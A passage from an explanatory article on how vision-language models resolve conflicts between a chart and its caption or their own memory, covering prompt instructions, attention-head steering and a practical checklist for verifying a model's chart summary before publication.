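|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.78 | −0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.11 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.59 | −0.26 | −0.47 |

Telling the models to follow the chart moved the answers of 12 of the 15 significantly towards it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no room to improve, but GPT-5.5 had room and still showed no significant change. On one question comparing the revenues of IBM and Facebook, GPT-5.5 gave the chart's answer 97% of the time without the instruction and 29% of the time with it. It was always right when the company names were hidden, so it could read that chart.

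Telling models to follow known facts moved only seven of them significantly towards memory, and it moved two Qwen models towards the chart. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B's typical answer grew from 7 tokens to 212, and many of the longer answers began by going through the chart's values. Lee and colleagues suggest that this closer look at the chart outweighed the instruction, but they haven't tested this directly.

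If they are right, asking a model to list the values before it answers may work better than telling it what to rely on. On the standard chart-reading test with randomized data, such a prompt made 12 of the 15 models more accurate. Grok 4.20 improved from 38% to 71%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 80% to 73%, so the effect evidently has to be measured for each model.

These instructions address conflicts between the chart and the model's memory, so the experiment doesn't show that an instruction such as "follow the chart if the caption disagrees" would work. Earlier evidence is discouraging, since several models in the 2025 tests of "blind faith in text" followed wrong descriptions even though the prompt warned that the text might contain errors. Even when an instruction works, a model that always follows the chart will repeat any misprints in it.

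### Adjusting the model's attention

Researchers can change how much attention a model gives each source instead of asking it to favour one. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) first look for the attention heads that influence which source the model follows. They give the model an image and a text that support different answers, then run it again with each alone. For each head, they copy its output from the image-only run into the run with both sources and measure how far the answer shifts towards the one the image supports. They repeat this with the text-only run, measuring the shift towards the text's answer. A head scores highly only if both copies shift the answer in the expected direction. Ten examples are enough to find the most influential heads.

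While the model answers a new question, a program changes these heads' attention scores. To favour the image, it adds an amount $b$ to the score of every image token and subtracts it from the score of every token in the text:

$$\tilde{a}_{\text{image}} = a_{\text{image}} + b, \qquad \tilde{a}_{\text{text}} = a_{\text{text}} - b$$

The attention a token receives is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its score. If an image token and a text token start with equal scores and $b$ is 0.5, the image token receives $e^{0.5-(-0.5)} = e \approx 2.7$ times as much attention as the text token. Reversing the signs favours the text.

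The model still receives both the image and the text, which matters because accurate text helps. In a preliminary test without steering, a Qwen3 model answered 85.4% of questions correctly from the image alone and 94.5% when a text agreed with the image. When the text contradicted the image, only 47.3% of its answers matched the image. Pan and colleagues therefore also designed an adaptive version, which compares the model's predictions from each source alone and steers harder when they disagree. This version doesn't determine which source is right, so a person still has to choose which to trust.

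The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which people who use Claude, GPT or Gemini through an app don't have. The adaptive version also has to process each source separately for every question. Pan and colleagues present it as a general method for images and text, not as a remedy for charts, and their examples are medical scans and driving. The method would have difficulty with a chart that the model reads poorly, because paying more attention to the image can't restore a value that the encoder has already lost. It would need testing on charts with false captions before anyone used it for charts.

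Training might produce a more lasting change, but only if it targets the right problem. Extra training on ordinary chart questions didn't help a small Qwen model recognise misleading captions. VisDeception (Mahbub et al.) proposes training models to resist misleading designs, but tests only the structured description.

### Publishing a model's summary of a chart

Someone who has to publish a model's chart summary can use the parts of these remedies that need no special access. No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a weakness found in the experiments.

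1. Crop the title and any comments out of the image, but keep the axis labels, units and legend. In a new conversation, ask the model for a table of the values and a short summary. Repeat this in another new conversation to see how much the answers vary without any change in the text.
2. Start a third conversation, give the model the complete chart with its title and caption, and make the same request.
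3. Compare the values first, then the trends, the comparisons that each summary mentions and any causes it gives.
4. Check each difference against the published data. If the data aren't available, have a person read the chart. Check the main figures even where all the readings agree, because a model can misread the same bar every time.
5. If a conflict remains, report it in the published summary.

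Suppose the caption of the unemployment chart says that the rate "fell to 7% in 2016 before rising again". The model reports 9% in both readings without the caption and 7% in the reading with it. If the published data give 9%, the summary should use that figure and mention that the caption is wrong. If nobody can find the data, the summary could read, "The chart shows about 9% for 2016, but its caption gives 7%."

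A difference between the readings with and without the text isn't always an error. If the caption adds legitimate context, such as a change of definition, the published summary should keep it. An omission is easier to miss than a changed number. For example, under the title "Youth unemployment has fallen since 2010", the model may leave out the rise after 2016 that it reported when the title was hidden, and the editor should put it back in.
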